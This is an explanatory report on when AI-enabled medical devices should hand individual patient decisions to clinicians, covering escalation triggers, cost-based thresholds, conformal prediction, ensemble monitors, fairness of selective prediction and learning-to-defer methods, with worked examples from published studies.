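# Runtime escalation in AI-enabled medical devices: when a model should hand a decision back to a clinician

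## What is runtime escalation, and how does it differ from oversight of model changes?

Runtime escalation occurs when a medical device in use that runs on artificial intelligence (AI) passes the decision on a particular patient to a person instead of making it or acting on it itself. Some devices do this for certain cases and decide the rest themselves. Oversight of model changes, in which people approve new versions of the underlying model before release, serves a different purpose.

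IDx-DR checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye and send them to a server. If the photographs are good enough, the clinic gets one of two results: either the software has detected "more than mild" retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should come back in 12 months. If the photographs are poor, the clinic gets no result and, according to the label, staff should retest the patient immediately or refer them to a specialist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

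To regulators, a device is a product with a medical purpose, and software alone can qualify. The intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, including which patients and equipment it covers. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, IDx-DR is intended for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, using pictures from one model of camera. Inference is running the model, after it has been trained, on a new patient's photographs. The trigger is the rule or signal that takes a case away from the device, which here is a check of image quality. A positive result also sends the patient to a specialist, but it isn't an escalation because the device has already made the decision and the referral only carries it out.

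An image-quality check does not enforce the intended use. The analysis software needs only the photographs, according to the FDA filing for a later version in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, so a patient previously diagnosed with retinopathy would presumably still get a result unless the clinic's staff noticed the earlier diagnosis.

Coverage is the share of cases the device decides itself. In the trial behind the 2018 authorisation, the device gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a usable grading from specialist readers, a coverage of 96.1%. The FDA counts 33 patients without a result in one place and 38 in another. Of the 38, ten had the disease, about the same proportion as among the patients who did get a result.

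Coverage can also be low by design. ChestLink reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist only when it classes the film as "high-confidence normal", and leaves every other film to a human (AuntMinnie, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). In a test on 1,529 films from the Copenhagen region, it picked out 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8% of all the films (Radiology Today). Its sensitivity of 99.1% implies that it would also have reported about ten of the 1,100 abnormal films as normal, though the researchers found no major mistakes.

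A trigger can fail in two ways. It can miss an escalation, so the device keeps a case that should have gone to a human, or it can escalate needlessly, sending a human a case the device could safely have decided. The FDA calls these under-escalation and over-escalation, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* evaluated a retinal AI at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade from the photographs, including 21 with cataract. The AI rejected only four eyes, all among those 50. If the human graders were right, it missed 46 escalations and made no needless ones.

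The AI kept 46 eyes that needed a human, which is 92% of the eyes that needed one and under 7% of all the eyes it kept. The 92% is the trigger's miss rate, while the 7% is closer to what a clinic would notice.

A wrong result is not always a missed escalation. IDx-DR gave a negative result for 25 patients who had more than mild retinopathy. Whether those cases should have gone to a human depends on whether anything at the time marked them as doubtful and whether the human would have done better.

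### Who sees the case

Devices and clinicians can share the work in three broad ways. Under full review, a human looks at every output before anything happens. Under action with exceptions, the device acts on most cases and sends the rest to a human. Under action alone, the device acts on every case and has no way to send one to a human.

Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use a similar scheme but divide the categories differently. Their "human-in-the-loop" category means full review. In "human-on-the-loop" systems, the AI acts first and staff check afterwards, with some cases going to staff under preset criteria. Their "automated" systems also keep established escalation pathways, and people resolve the escalated cases. This report therefore counts both "human-on-the-loop" and "automated" systems as action with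 exceptions, and readers can't tell from the word "automated" alone whether a device can hand cases to a person.

Escalation matters most under action with exceptions, where a clinician sees a case before the device acts only if a trigger fires. For example, no radiologist sees a normal-looking film that ChestLink reports by itself. Under full review, if a trigger fails, the clinician gets no warning but still sees the case, and may or may not catch the problem. Under action alone, there is no trigger, so safety depends on the model's average accuracy and on how narrowly the manufacturer has defined the intended use.

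How much later checks help depends on the disease. Poursoltan and colleagues emphasise whether staff can still detect and correct errors when they review cases afterwards. With retinopathy they often can, because the disease progresses slowly and a patient whom a device wrongly clears has another chance at the next screening. The FDA relied on this reasoning when it authorised IDx-DR. Sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, can kill within hours or days, so a weekly audit would come too late for the patient.

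A system may operate differently in practice than its protocol describes. The Moga system had an exit for ungradable eyes but used it for only 0.6% of them, so it acted almost entirely alone. Less human involvement is not always the goal, and Poursoltan and colleagues expect full review to remain the right arrangement for many applications.

### Approving a version and deciding a case

Model changes have a separate safeguard, which in the United States is often a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In it, the manufacturer describes which modifications it may make to a device, how it will develop and test them, and what their impact could be. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes inside its limits need no new submission. The first PCCPs appeared around 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated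 Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). UK regulations do not yet formalise such plans, though the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports their use.

A PCCP governs which version of a model may be used, while escalation governs who decides a particular patient's case. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates the first job by applying preset release rules to each new version of a medical model. The researchers tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, using intensive-care records from 20,336 patients at one hospital and setting aside 4,067 of those patients as a fixed test set. They trained a first version, retrained it ten times as new data came in, and applied the rules to all 11 versions.

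The software checked each version in a fixed order:

1. If sensitivity, the share of septic patients the model catches, was below 0.65 on the fixed test, it rejected the version.
2. If performance was close to the floor, or sensitivity had fallen more than 0.015 below the first approved version's 0.723, it called for clinical review.
3. If between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs in the new data had shifted, it gave conditional approval, meaning release with closer monitoring.
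4. Otherwise it approved the version.

Versions 0 to 5, which used ordinary data from one hospital, all passed. For version 6, the researchers mixed in patients from a second hospital, and the shift in the data led to conditional approval. Version 7 had a sensitivity of 0.702 and went to clinical review. The software approved versions 8 and 9. For version 10, the researchers deliberately corrupted the training data, including by flipping 80% of the positive labels. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, and the software rejected it. The eight approvals in eleven versions can't be used to estimate how often real updates would fail, because Afdideh and colleagues designed the later batches to produce every decision at least once. Version 8 was approved with a sensitivity of 0.697, which is further below the reference than version 7's, so under the written rule it seems it should also have gone to review.

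All 11 decisions were about versions of the model, not individual patients. The people doing "clinical review" would be examining a candidate model, although the term sounds like escalation. AEGIS also has an alarm for the version already in use, which went off twice, but it concerns the model's performance on a whole batch of patients. The design does send individual uncertain cases to experts, but it does so to have them settle the right label before the cases enter its datasets.

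The steps would be different for a patient in a hospital bed. The released model estimates her risk from her vital signs and blood tests. A trigger compares that estimate, or some other signal, with a preset rule. The device then either acts or calls a clinician, who has to decide while the patient waits. No one reviews the model version's approval at this stage.

A model may deserve its approval and still fail a particular patient, because approval rests on average performance. The first approved sepsis model in the simulation missed about 28% of the septic patients in the test set, and no release rule could have identified those patients in advance. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on a much larger scale. The study ran one version of a commercial model for a year at five British hospital sites without affecting care. The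 model classified 12,422 of 63,083 chest X-rays as normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The study reports this as 0.05% of all films, but it is about one in 400 of the films the model would have handled itself. These misses occurred without any update to the model, and most involved subtle or overlapping lesions.

A device's surroundings can also change while its model stays the same. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which records delegates' comments at a February 2026 meeting and is not agency policy, notes that new deployment conditions or data inputs can affect outcomes even if nobody modifies the product. The delegates thought a PCCP probably wouldn't cover such cases, since it governs planned changes to the product itself. They would leave these cases to monitoring after release or to the hospital's own governance.

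Runtime escalation and oversight of model changes overlap when an update alters the trigger for escalation. In 2022 the FDA cleared a version of IDx-DR with a new image-quality classifier, which serves as that trigger. The manufacturer reran the software on 850 patients from the original trial. Sensitivity barely changed, going from 87.37% to 87.69%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, also barely changed, going from 89.53% to 90.07%. But the share of patients who got a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%, or ten fewer people. The shift was small and in the cautious direction, and it was documented because the manufacturer reported coverage alongside accuracy. Ten is a net figure, so more patients than that may have gained or lost a result.

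A shift can also go unreported. Afdideh and colleagues concede that a model can keep identical aggregate performance "while dramatically shifting where it is uncertain", and that their system might not detect this. Suppose a device clears a patient when the model puts the chance of disease below 5%, and hands everyone else over to a clinician. An update then lowers all the model's estimates without changing the order of the patients, so those who used to get 8% now get 4%. The device now clears patients it used to hand over. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, stays the same because it depends only on that order. Deciding whether the device should clear these patients requires checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and what actually happens, which a test of ranking doesn't measure.

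Several small updates could do the same thing gradually. Delegates at the MHRA workshop strongly agreed that someone has to track cumulative change, and thought that a change is more likely to be significant if it reduces human oversight. A PCCP that lets a manufacturer retrain the model without requiring it to report coverage would leave this gap open.

A device can have runtime escalation without oversight of model changes, and vice versa. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes a device that learns continuously with no human controlling what it learns, but that a human can still control during clinical use through an override or an emergency stop.

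### Overrides and repeat photographs

Escalation and override both end with a clinician in charge, but the device starts an escalation, while a clinician starts an override after noticing something wrong. An override therefore needs someone who is already watching, and under action with exceptions there often isn't anyone.

Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, argues that current clinical systems rely too heavily on oversight from outside the model. Roy proposes that the model assess its own uncertainty, check whether its output fits the clinical context, watch for ethical problems, and call a human when any of these checks fails. The proposal is conceptual, with some mathematics, and has not been tested clinically. The criticism seems fair for a product like ChestLink, where no radiologist is there to object. The Moga results give reason to doubt the remedy, because that device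 had an internal check that let through nearly every eye it should have stopped.

A request for more information also differs from escalation, because the decision stays with the device. In the IDx-DR trial, 64.7% of patients needed only one round of photographs. The rest needed at least one retry, and about a fifth of all patients needed three. Most patients who needed a retry still got a result. Counting every failed round as an escalation would put the rate at 35%, when only about 4% of patients finished with no result and needed a human to decide.

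When to stop retrying matters to the patient because repeated failure can be a sign of disease. According to the IDx-DR label, someone whose photographs still fail after drops have widened the pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, and should see an eye specialist. The 2022 version added an "exam completed" message for when repeated attempts have all produced poor images, perhaps because operators had not found it obvious when to stop.

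## What signals can tell a device that it should not decide a case?

A device can look for signs that it should not decide a case in the data it receives, the patient's record or the model's own output. Different triggers detect different problems, so a patient who does not set off one may set off another.

IDx-DR's image check detects unusable input. A blurred photograph, a missing blood test or a loose sensor leaves a model with too little information. A device can check for these problems before it runs the model, without assessing the disease.

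Other triggers detect patients outside the device's intended use. A simple rule can compare the patient's age, diagnosis and equipment with the label and refuse the case if they do not match. The rule works only if the device receives that information, and IDx-DR does not receive it.

An out-of-distribution input is a case unlike those in the model's training data. Even a patient who fits the device's label can be such a case. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, points out that this can happen to someone from a well-represented group. If the training images from her age and ethnic group all look much alike, and hers doesn't, the device may fail on her. An older scanner or a different technique can also make an image unfamiliar. Coleman proposes software that would compare each patient's image with the device's training and test images before the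 device runs. If the software warned of a mismatch, the doctor could skip the device, ask for extra confirmation or put less trust in the result. Nobody seems to have built this yet, and Coleman does not expect it to remove the uncertainty. One difficulty is that the model won't necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong.

Low confidence is a separate signal from unfamiliar input, because a model can be confident about a kind of case it was never trained on. A classifier trained on seven skin conditions has to divide its probability among those seven even when the picture shows an eighth, and it may give one of them 95%. Withholding the output when confidence is low is called selective prediction. BoneView, which looks for fractures on X-rays, can return "doubtful" as well as positive or negative, and *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* analysed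 its doubtful findings as a separate category. Language models can also state their confidence in words, which raises further problems.

Disagreement among models can signal that a device should not decide a case. If several models give different answers for the same scan, at least one of them is wrong.

A device should hand a case to a clinician when the patient has a clinical danger sign, however confident the model is. Someone who tells a screening clinic that she suddenly lost the sight in one eye yesterday needs an eye doctor, even if her retinal photographs look healthy. This trigger doesn't depend on the model, so it still works when the model is badly wrong.

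Roy's AI-Instigated Human Oversight, which is still untested, combines several of these signals in four layers. Three check uncertainty, clinical context and ethics, and the fourth enforces the handover. The context layer also checks whether the system can explain its output, and the ethics layer checks "proxy alignment", which presumably means whether the model tracks what clinicians care about or only a stand-in for it. Poor images and danger signs have no separate layer, though the context layer might cover them. Adding triggers reduces missed escalations but increases needless ones, so the workload would be worth testing. If each of the three detecting layers needlessly escalated 5% of the cases the device could safely decide, independently of the others, together they would send 14% of those cases to a human.

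### When a review is worth its cost

A trigger based on a score needs a threshold. The usual reasoning for setting one goes back to C. K. Chow, who wrote about machines that recognise printed characters. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, credits a 1970 paper by Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

Suppose a human review costs r, an error costs C, and the reviewer is always right. Let p be the probability that the device's decision on this patient is wrong. If the device decides, the expected cost is p × C. If it hands the case over, the cost is r. Handing over therefore costs less when p is greater than r/C.

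With r = 1 and C = 20, the threshold is 5%. If the device keeps a case with a 4% chance of error, the expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 from a review. If the chance of error is 10%, the expected loss is 2, so the case should go to a human.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients each have a 1% chance of a wrong decision by the device, and the other 100 each have a 15% chance. Each error counts as 20 penalty points and each human review as 1. If the device decides every case, it makes 24 errors on average, for a total of 480 points. If humans review every case, the total is 1,000. If the device hands over only the 100 doubtful cases, the reviews add 100 points and the nine errors expected in the other cases add 180, for a total of 280.

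Missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so the same reasoning gives two thresholds. If the penalty is 20 for a missed disease, 4 for a false alarm and still 1 for a review, the device should clear patients whose chance of disease is below 5%, report disease when the chance is above 75%, and send everyone in between to a human.

The rule also explains why danger signs need their own trigger. If an error would be 1,000 times as bad as a review, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A developer would need about 3,000 similar cases without a single error to be reasonably sure that the true error rate was that low. Few developers have that much data on a rare emergency, so it is simpler to send every patient with a danger sign to a clinician.

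Real reviewers make mistakes, which lowers the value of a handover. The rule also depends on calibration. Suppose the device reports a 4% chance of error for each of 100 patients, but 12 of its decisions are wrong. It decides all 100 cases because 4% is below the threshold, and the errors cost 240. Reviewing all of them would have cost 100. A device that overstates its chance of error causes unnecessary reviews.

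A developer can correct some calibration errors by changing the escalation threshold. If a device always reports a third of the true error rate, its developer can lower the threshold from 5% to about 1.7%. But if the device understates the risk for one disease and overstates it for another, no single threshold works for both.

### The risk-coverage curve

Developers often don't know r and C, so they try many thresholds. For each one, they record the coverage and the error rate among the cases the device keeps. They plot these values as a risk-coverage curve. If the confidence score is useful, the error rate falls as the device hands over more cases.

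Doku produced such figures for 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of US patient records. The model had to assign each stay to one of 12 care pathways.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Errors among the cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The model was wrong about most patients, but its confidence score identified a small group for which it was nearly always right. Whether that is useful depends on the harm from errors and the burden of human review. Only the last row would meet a 5% limit on errors, and humans would then handle more than 99% of cases.

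The curve shows the average error rate across the cases the device keeps, while Chow's rule applies to each case. At a threshold of 0.8, the device gets 7.0% of the cases it keeps wrong. Roughly 90 of those cases are above 0.95, where it is almost always right, so the error rate among the other 210 or so must be about 9%. Similarly, a device with an average error rate of 4% may still keep a group of cases in which it gets 15% wrong.

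Doku's theorem states when raising the confidence threshold can never reduce accuracy on the cases the device keeps. For any two thresholds, accuracy among the cases between them must be no higher than accuracy among the cases above both. Doku calls this condition "no inversion zones". Accuracy at the lower threshold is a weighted average of accuracy in these two groups, so handing over the cases in between reduces accuracy only if the device is more accurate on them than on the rest. A stricter condition, which guarantees the first, is that the device is always at least as likely to be right on a case where its confidence is higher.

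As Doku says, this amounts to requiring that confidence means what it should. A developer can check this easily by sorting test cases into bands of confidence and looking for any band with lower accuracy than the one below it. In the hospital data, accuracy rose with each of the five bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest.

The condition can fail when conditions change over time. Doku tested this on film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the confidence signal. For new users, about whom the system lacked data, dropping the least certain predictions steadily reduced the error. When the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, dropping the least certain 10% reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none. The system was most confident about people with long rating histories, and some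 of them had changed their tastes.

Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not help, because the signal put the cases in the wrong order. Disagreement among five versions of the model worked better, and the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 at the same 25%. A hospital that replaces its scanners could face a similar problem, since the model may be confident because of thousands of older images that don't resemble the new ones. Doku's evidence for this kind of failure comes mainly from one set of film ratings, though, and medical data may behave differently.

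### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. The developer runs a trained model on new cases with known answers, called the calibration set. For each case, the model lists possible answers, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold so that the list contains the right answer in, say, 90% of the calibration cases. In use, the device might list "mole" alone for a clear picture and "mole or melanoma" for a doubtful one.

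The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of the lists for new cases from the same population will contain the right answer. Researchers also call this percentage "coverage", but it is a different measure from the share of cases a device decides. The method makes no assumptions about how the model works.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that it is incorrect to use the method as a trigger, with the device acting when the list has one answer and handing over when it has more. For example, suppose a test has two possible answers, benign and malignant, and the list is guaranteed to include the right one for 90% of patients. A device could meet that guarantee by listing both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. With the one-answer trigger, it would then act only on the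 patients it had got wrong. Real models are usually more accurate than this on one-answer cases, but that is because their confidence scores are informative, and the guarantee adds nothing to that accuracy.

The average can also hide poor results for particular patients. In a hypothetical population where 95% of patients are white and the rest are Black, a method that works for 92% of white patients and only 62% of Black patients still reaches 90% overall. Mehrtens and colleagues found the same pattern by disease when they tested the method on photographs of seven skin conditions. It exceeded its target for ordinary moles but fell short for every other condition, including melanoma. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that the standard method met its 90% target overall on hospital records but missed it for several clinically important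 groups. Developers can calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough labelled cases from every group, which are hard to get for rare diseases.

The guarantee also does not hold when the population changes. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models on tissue slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others, and the results fell below the guaranteed level. They fell below it again when the clinics stayed the same and only the proportion of slides with tumours changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, so a manufacturer might need a labelled set from every hospital that buys the device. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that even without such changes, results in a particular hospital can fall below the target by chance.

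To decide which cases a device should keep, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend that the developer set a confidence threshold so that, with a chosen probability, accuracy among the cases above it is at least a chosen level. Accuracy among those cases is what matters for escalation. The procedure needs a lot of data because a strict threshold leaves few calibration cases above it. With 10,000 tissue images instead of 1,000, the researchers could guarantee higher accuracy. The guarantee is still an average over the cases the device keeps.

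### Agreement among models

Many methods for measuring a model's uncertainty need access to its internals, which hospitals usually don't have for the commercial AI they buy. Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model works without that access. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes how it checks software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five other models, each with a different design, analyze the same scan, and the score is the percentage of them that agree with the main model. Preset thresholds turn the score into increased, similar or decreased confidence, which the radiologist sees as green, yellow or red.

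The researchers tested the monitor on over 2,900 scans, with one FDA-cleared product and one open-source model as the main model. According to Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, the monitor raised confidence in more than half of the cases, and in 4% it failed to detect that the main model was wrong. If that means 4% of all scans, we can't calculate the miss rate without knowing how often the main model was wrong. If it was wrong on 10% of the scans, for example, the monitor would have missed two in five of its errors.

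The monitor performed best when the main model reported a bleed. It improved accuracy on those scans by up to 38.57% in relative terms, with false alarms below 1%, whether 5% or 30% of patients had a bleed (Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*). These gains appear to be calculated from the models' outputs and the known answers, assuming that a radiologist corrects every error the monitor flags.

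When the main model reported no bleed, the benefit of the warnings depended on how common bleeds were. The warnings were worth having when the rate was 30%, which is typical of emergency departments. At 5%, which is typical of outpatients, the main model's negative results were already 98% accurate, and the researchers concluded that false alarms outweighed the gains.

An invented example shows why, and also why the conclusion depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than a second look. Of 1,000 negative results at 98% accuracy, 20 are wrong. If the monitor flags half of those and 5% of the correct ones, radiologists get ten useful warnings and 49 false alarms. The warnings are still worthwhile if missing a bleed is 20 times as bad as having to take a second look, because catching ten errors is then worth 200 second looks and requires only 59. The Stanford conclusion must rest on a different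 ratio or on a weaker monitor.

Four or five extra models worked best. Training them on a quarter of the available data, 4,592 patients, worked nearly as well as using all of it. Each new task still needs its own labelled data, which smaller hospitals may not have. The monitor also performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups.

In this setting a radiologist looks at every scan and uses the signal only to decide how carefully to look. A device that acted alone on the green cases would rely much more heavily on the monitor. Models can agree and all be wrong. Fang and colleagues found that the monitor tended to fail on very faint bleeds and on things that look like bleeds, which radiologists also find difficult.

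### Confident errors

A 95% confidence threshold won't stop a wrong answer that the model gives with 99% confidence. Raising the threshold to 99.5% would catch the error but also hand over to a clinician most of the cases the model gets right. The roughly ten abnormal films that ChestLink would have cleared in its Copenhagen test were errors of this kind.

A model's confidence can be especially misleading for rare diseases. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that use intensive-care records and chest X-rays to detect 25 conditions. They used the standard measure of calibration, which groups predictions with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For their main model, the average gap over the 25 conditions was 2.1 percentage points, but it was 49 points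 among patients who had the condition being predicted.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can produce this contrast, so it is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. If a model gives 100 people an 8% risk and eight of them turn out to be ill, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate for each of those eight was 92 points short of 100%. The study's figures for one group of upper respiratory diseases are similar, with a gap of 0.7 points overall and 92 points among patients who had them. From these figures, the model seems to have given affected patients an average risk of about 8%, and unaffected patients about 5.5%.

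A risk estimate of 8% implies fairly high confidence that the patient is healthy, so a confidence trigger tends not to send the case to a clinician. This is dangerous for the patients who do have the condition. A threshold strict enough to catch most of them would also send many healthy patients to a clinician.

Selective prediction did badly in this study. The main model's area under the ROC curve was 0.739 when it decided every case. Handing over its least certain cases should have raised that figure, but the average across thresholds was 0.705. Part of the drop may come from the measure itself, which becomes unstable when almost everyone left is healthy. Lechuga López and colleagues tried a common calibration fix that rescales all the confidence scores together. The average stayed at 0.705, as expected, because rescaling doesn't change how the cases rank. Giving rare conditions more weight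 in training raised the average to 0.764 for this model but more than doubled the overall calibration gap. Across the three model designs they tested, the gains from reweighting were small and rarely statistically significant. These results all come from one intensive-care dataset.

To catch an error that a model makes with high confidence, a device needs a signal other than that confidence. A danger-sign rule can provide one because it doesn't depend on the model. Disagreement among models can also help if the other models don't make the same mistake, but models trained on the same data are more likely to share it.

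### Unequal effects on patient groups

Handing over uncertain cases can make a device more accurate on average but less accurate for some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to use the tube as a sign of the disease. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need the device because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet.

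Jones and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models withheld more answers, but accuracy for the worst-served group did not always rise. It fell in photographs labelled by hair colour, and in chest X-rays it rose a little and then fell. In a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model withheld half of its answers, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

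A confidence threshold can lower a model's accuracy on a group of patients if the model gets most of that group's cases wrong, some of them with high confidence. The threshold removes the cases the model is least sure about, whether it has them right or wrong, so the confident errors remain. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 patients in a group right and its confidence follows a bell curve. If it hands the 50 cases it is least sure about to a clinician, it keeps about 17 correct decisions and 33 wrong ones, and its accuracy falls from 40% to 34%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, a stricter threshold improves a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below.

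Few approved devices would be wrong about most patients in any large group, but a group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall further behind the others. The researchers compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers overall but distributed them without regard to group. The actual models did worse for the worst-served group, including on the chest X-rays. When the researchers instead trained models to do well on their worst group, accuracy was more even from the start, and withholding uncertain answers then helped every group. That training needs data labelled by group, so the developer must already have thought to label features such as chest tubes.

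A shared threshold can produce different error rates across groups even when the model ranks patients equally well in each. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial difference in how well any of them ranked patients, at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But at a single shared threshold, error rates differed because one group's scores tended to be higher than another's. A device using that threshold would miss more disease in one group and raise more false alarms in the other. Separate thresholds can even out the error rates if the device has a record of the patient's group.

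Patient groups can also differ in how often the device hands their cases to a clinician. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data. Patients from those groups would more often have to wait for a human instead of getting an immediate answer from the device. They could end up better or worse off, depending on how long the wait is and how good the human decision is. Jones and colleagues measured only accuracy among the cases the models kept, and left the fairness of unequal handover rates to future work.

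## How can the choice take account of what the clinician would do?

A confidence threshold depends only on how likely the device is to be wrong, but the clinician who receives the case may find it just as hard. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send patients with these melanomas to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

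The earlier cost rule assumed that the reviewer is always right. Let h be the probability that the clinician gets this case wrong. If the device decides, the expected cost is p × C. If it hands the case over, the expected cost is r for the review plus h × C for the clinician's possible error. Handing over therefore has the lower expected cost when p is greater than r/C + h. With r = 1, C = 20 and h = 3%, the threshold rises from 5% to 8%. For a case where the device has a 7% chance of error, the expected cost is 1.4 if the device decides and 1.6 if it hands the case over.

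The choice should use the clinician's error rate on the doubtful cases, which may be higher than her average. Suppose each review costs 1, each error costs 20, and the device has a 15% chance of error on each of 100 doubtful cases. Keeping them all then has an expected cost of 300. If the clinician gets 3% of them wrong, handing them over costs 160, with 100 for the reviews and 60 for the errors. If the faint lesions that mislead the device also mislead her, and she gets 12% wrong, handing them over costs 340 and the device should keep them. A developer who knew only her average of 3% would set the threshold at an 8% chance of device error and hand them all over.

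A clinician can also do things that the device can't, such as examine the patient or order another test. This lowers h, sometimes by a lot, so handing over a case can make sense even when the model reads the image better than she does.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison. The system has a predictor, which makes the diagnosis, and a rejector, which chooses whether the predictor or the human decides. To train the system, the developer needs the input, the correct answer and the human's answer for each past case.

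Training aims to minimise the errors of the predictor and the human as a team. Let s be 1 if the rejector hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. The loss on one case is then:

(1 − s) × [predictor wrong] + s × ([human wrong] + r/C)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. A rejector that minimises the average loss hands over exactly when p is greater than r/C + h, so the training objective and the cost rule lead to the same handover decisions.

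The name "learning to defer" comes from Madras and colleagues' 2017 paper. Earlier methods gave a model a fixed penalty for every case it declined to decide. Madras and colleagues proved that this approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the human does equally well on every case. They tested their method with simulated decision-makers, one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent.

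Training such a system by directly minimising its count of errors is hard, so developers minimise a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, leads to the same decisions as minimising the errors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a consistent surrogate for tasks with more than two possible answers. When they used a version of the earlier loss to train a system on photographs of everyday objects, the system learned never to hand anything over.

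Their method treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. In every training case, the loss rewards a high score for the correct diagnosis. If the expert was right, it also rewards a high score for "hand over". Suppose that, for a certain kind of case, one diagnosis is right 80% of the time, another is right 20% of the time, and the expert is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 by their total of 1.9 gives the ideal scores of 42%, 11% and 47%. "Hand over" has the highest score, so the expert decides.

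Mozannar and Sontag trained the predictor and the rejector together, so the predictor could concentrate on cases the expert was bad at. This helped most when data or model capacity was limited. With 2,000 training images, the predictor and a simulated expert together were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% when separate models estimated the predictor's and the expert's confidence. With full training sets, the gain was only one or two percentage points. The experts in their chest X-ray test were also simulated.

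Real models have limited flexibility, which weakens the guarantee that consistency provides. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), training with surrogates of this family can miss a perfect division of work even when the chosen type of model allows one. Early systems also handed over more than they needed to. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty. For fluid around the lung, their system handed over 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct).

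Handing cases to a fair human does not necessarily make the team's decisions fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested this by measuring how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as offensive than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for a simulated human, but it grew to 45 when a rule gave each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident. Their own method did not do significantly better.

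### CoDoC

A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial diagnostic model, and the manufacturer may have authorisation only for a fixed version. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) therefore leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate rejector. Google researchers published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that training CoDoC requires three facts about each past case, but not the images: the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient had the disease.

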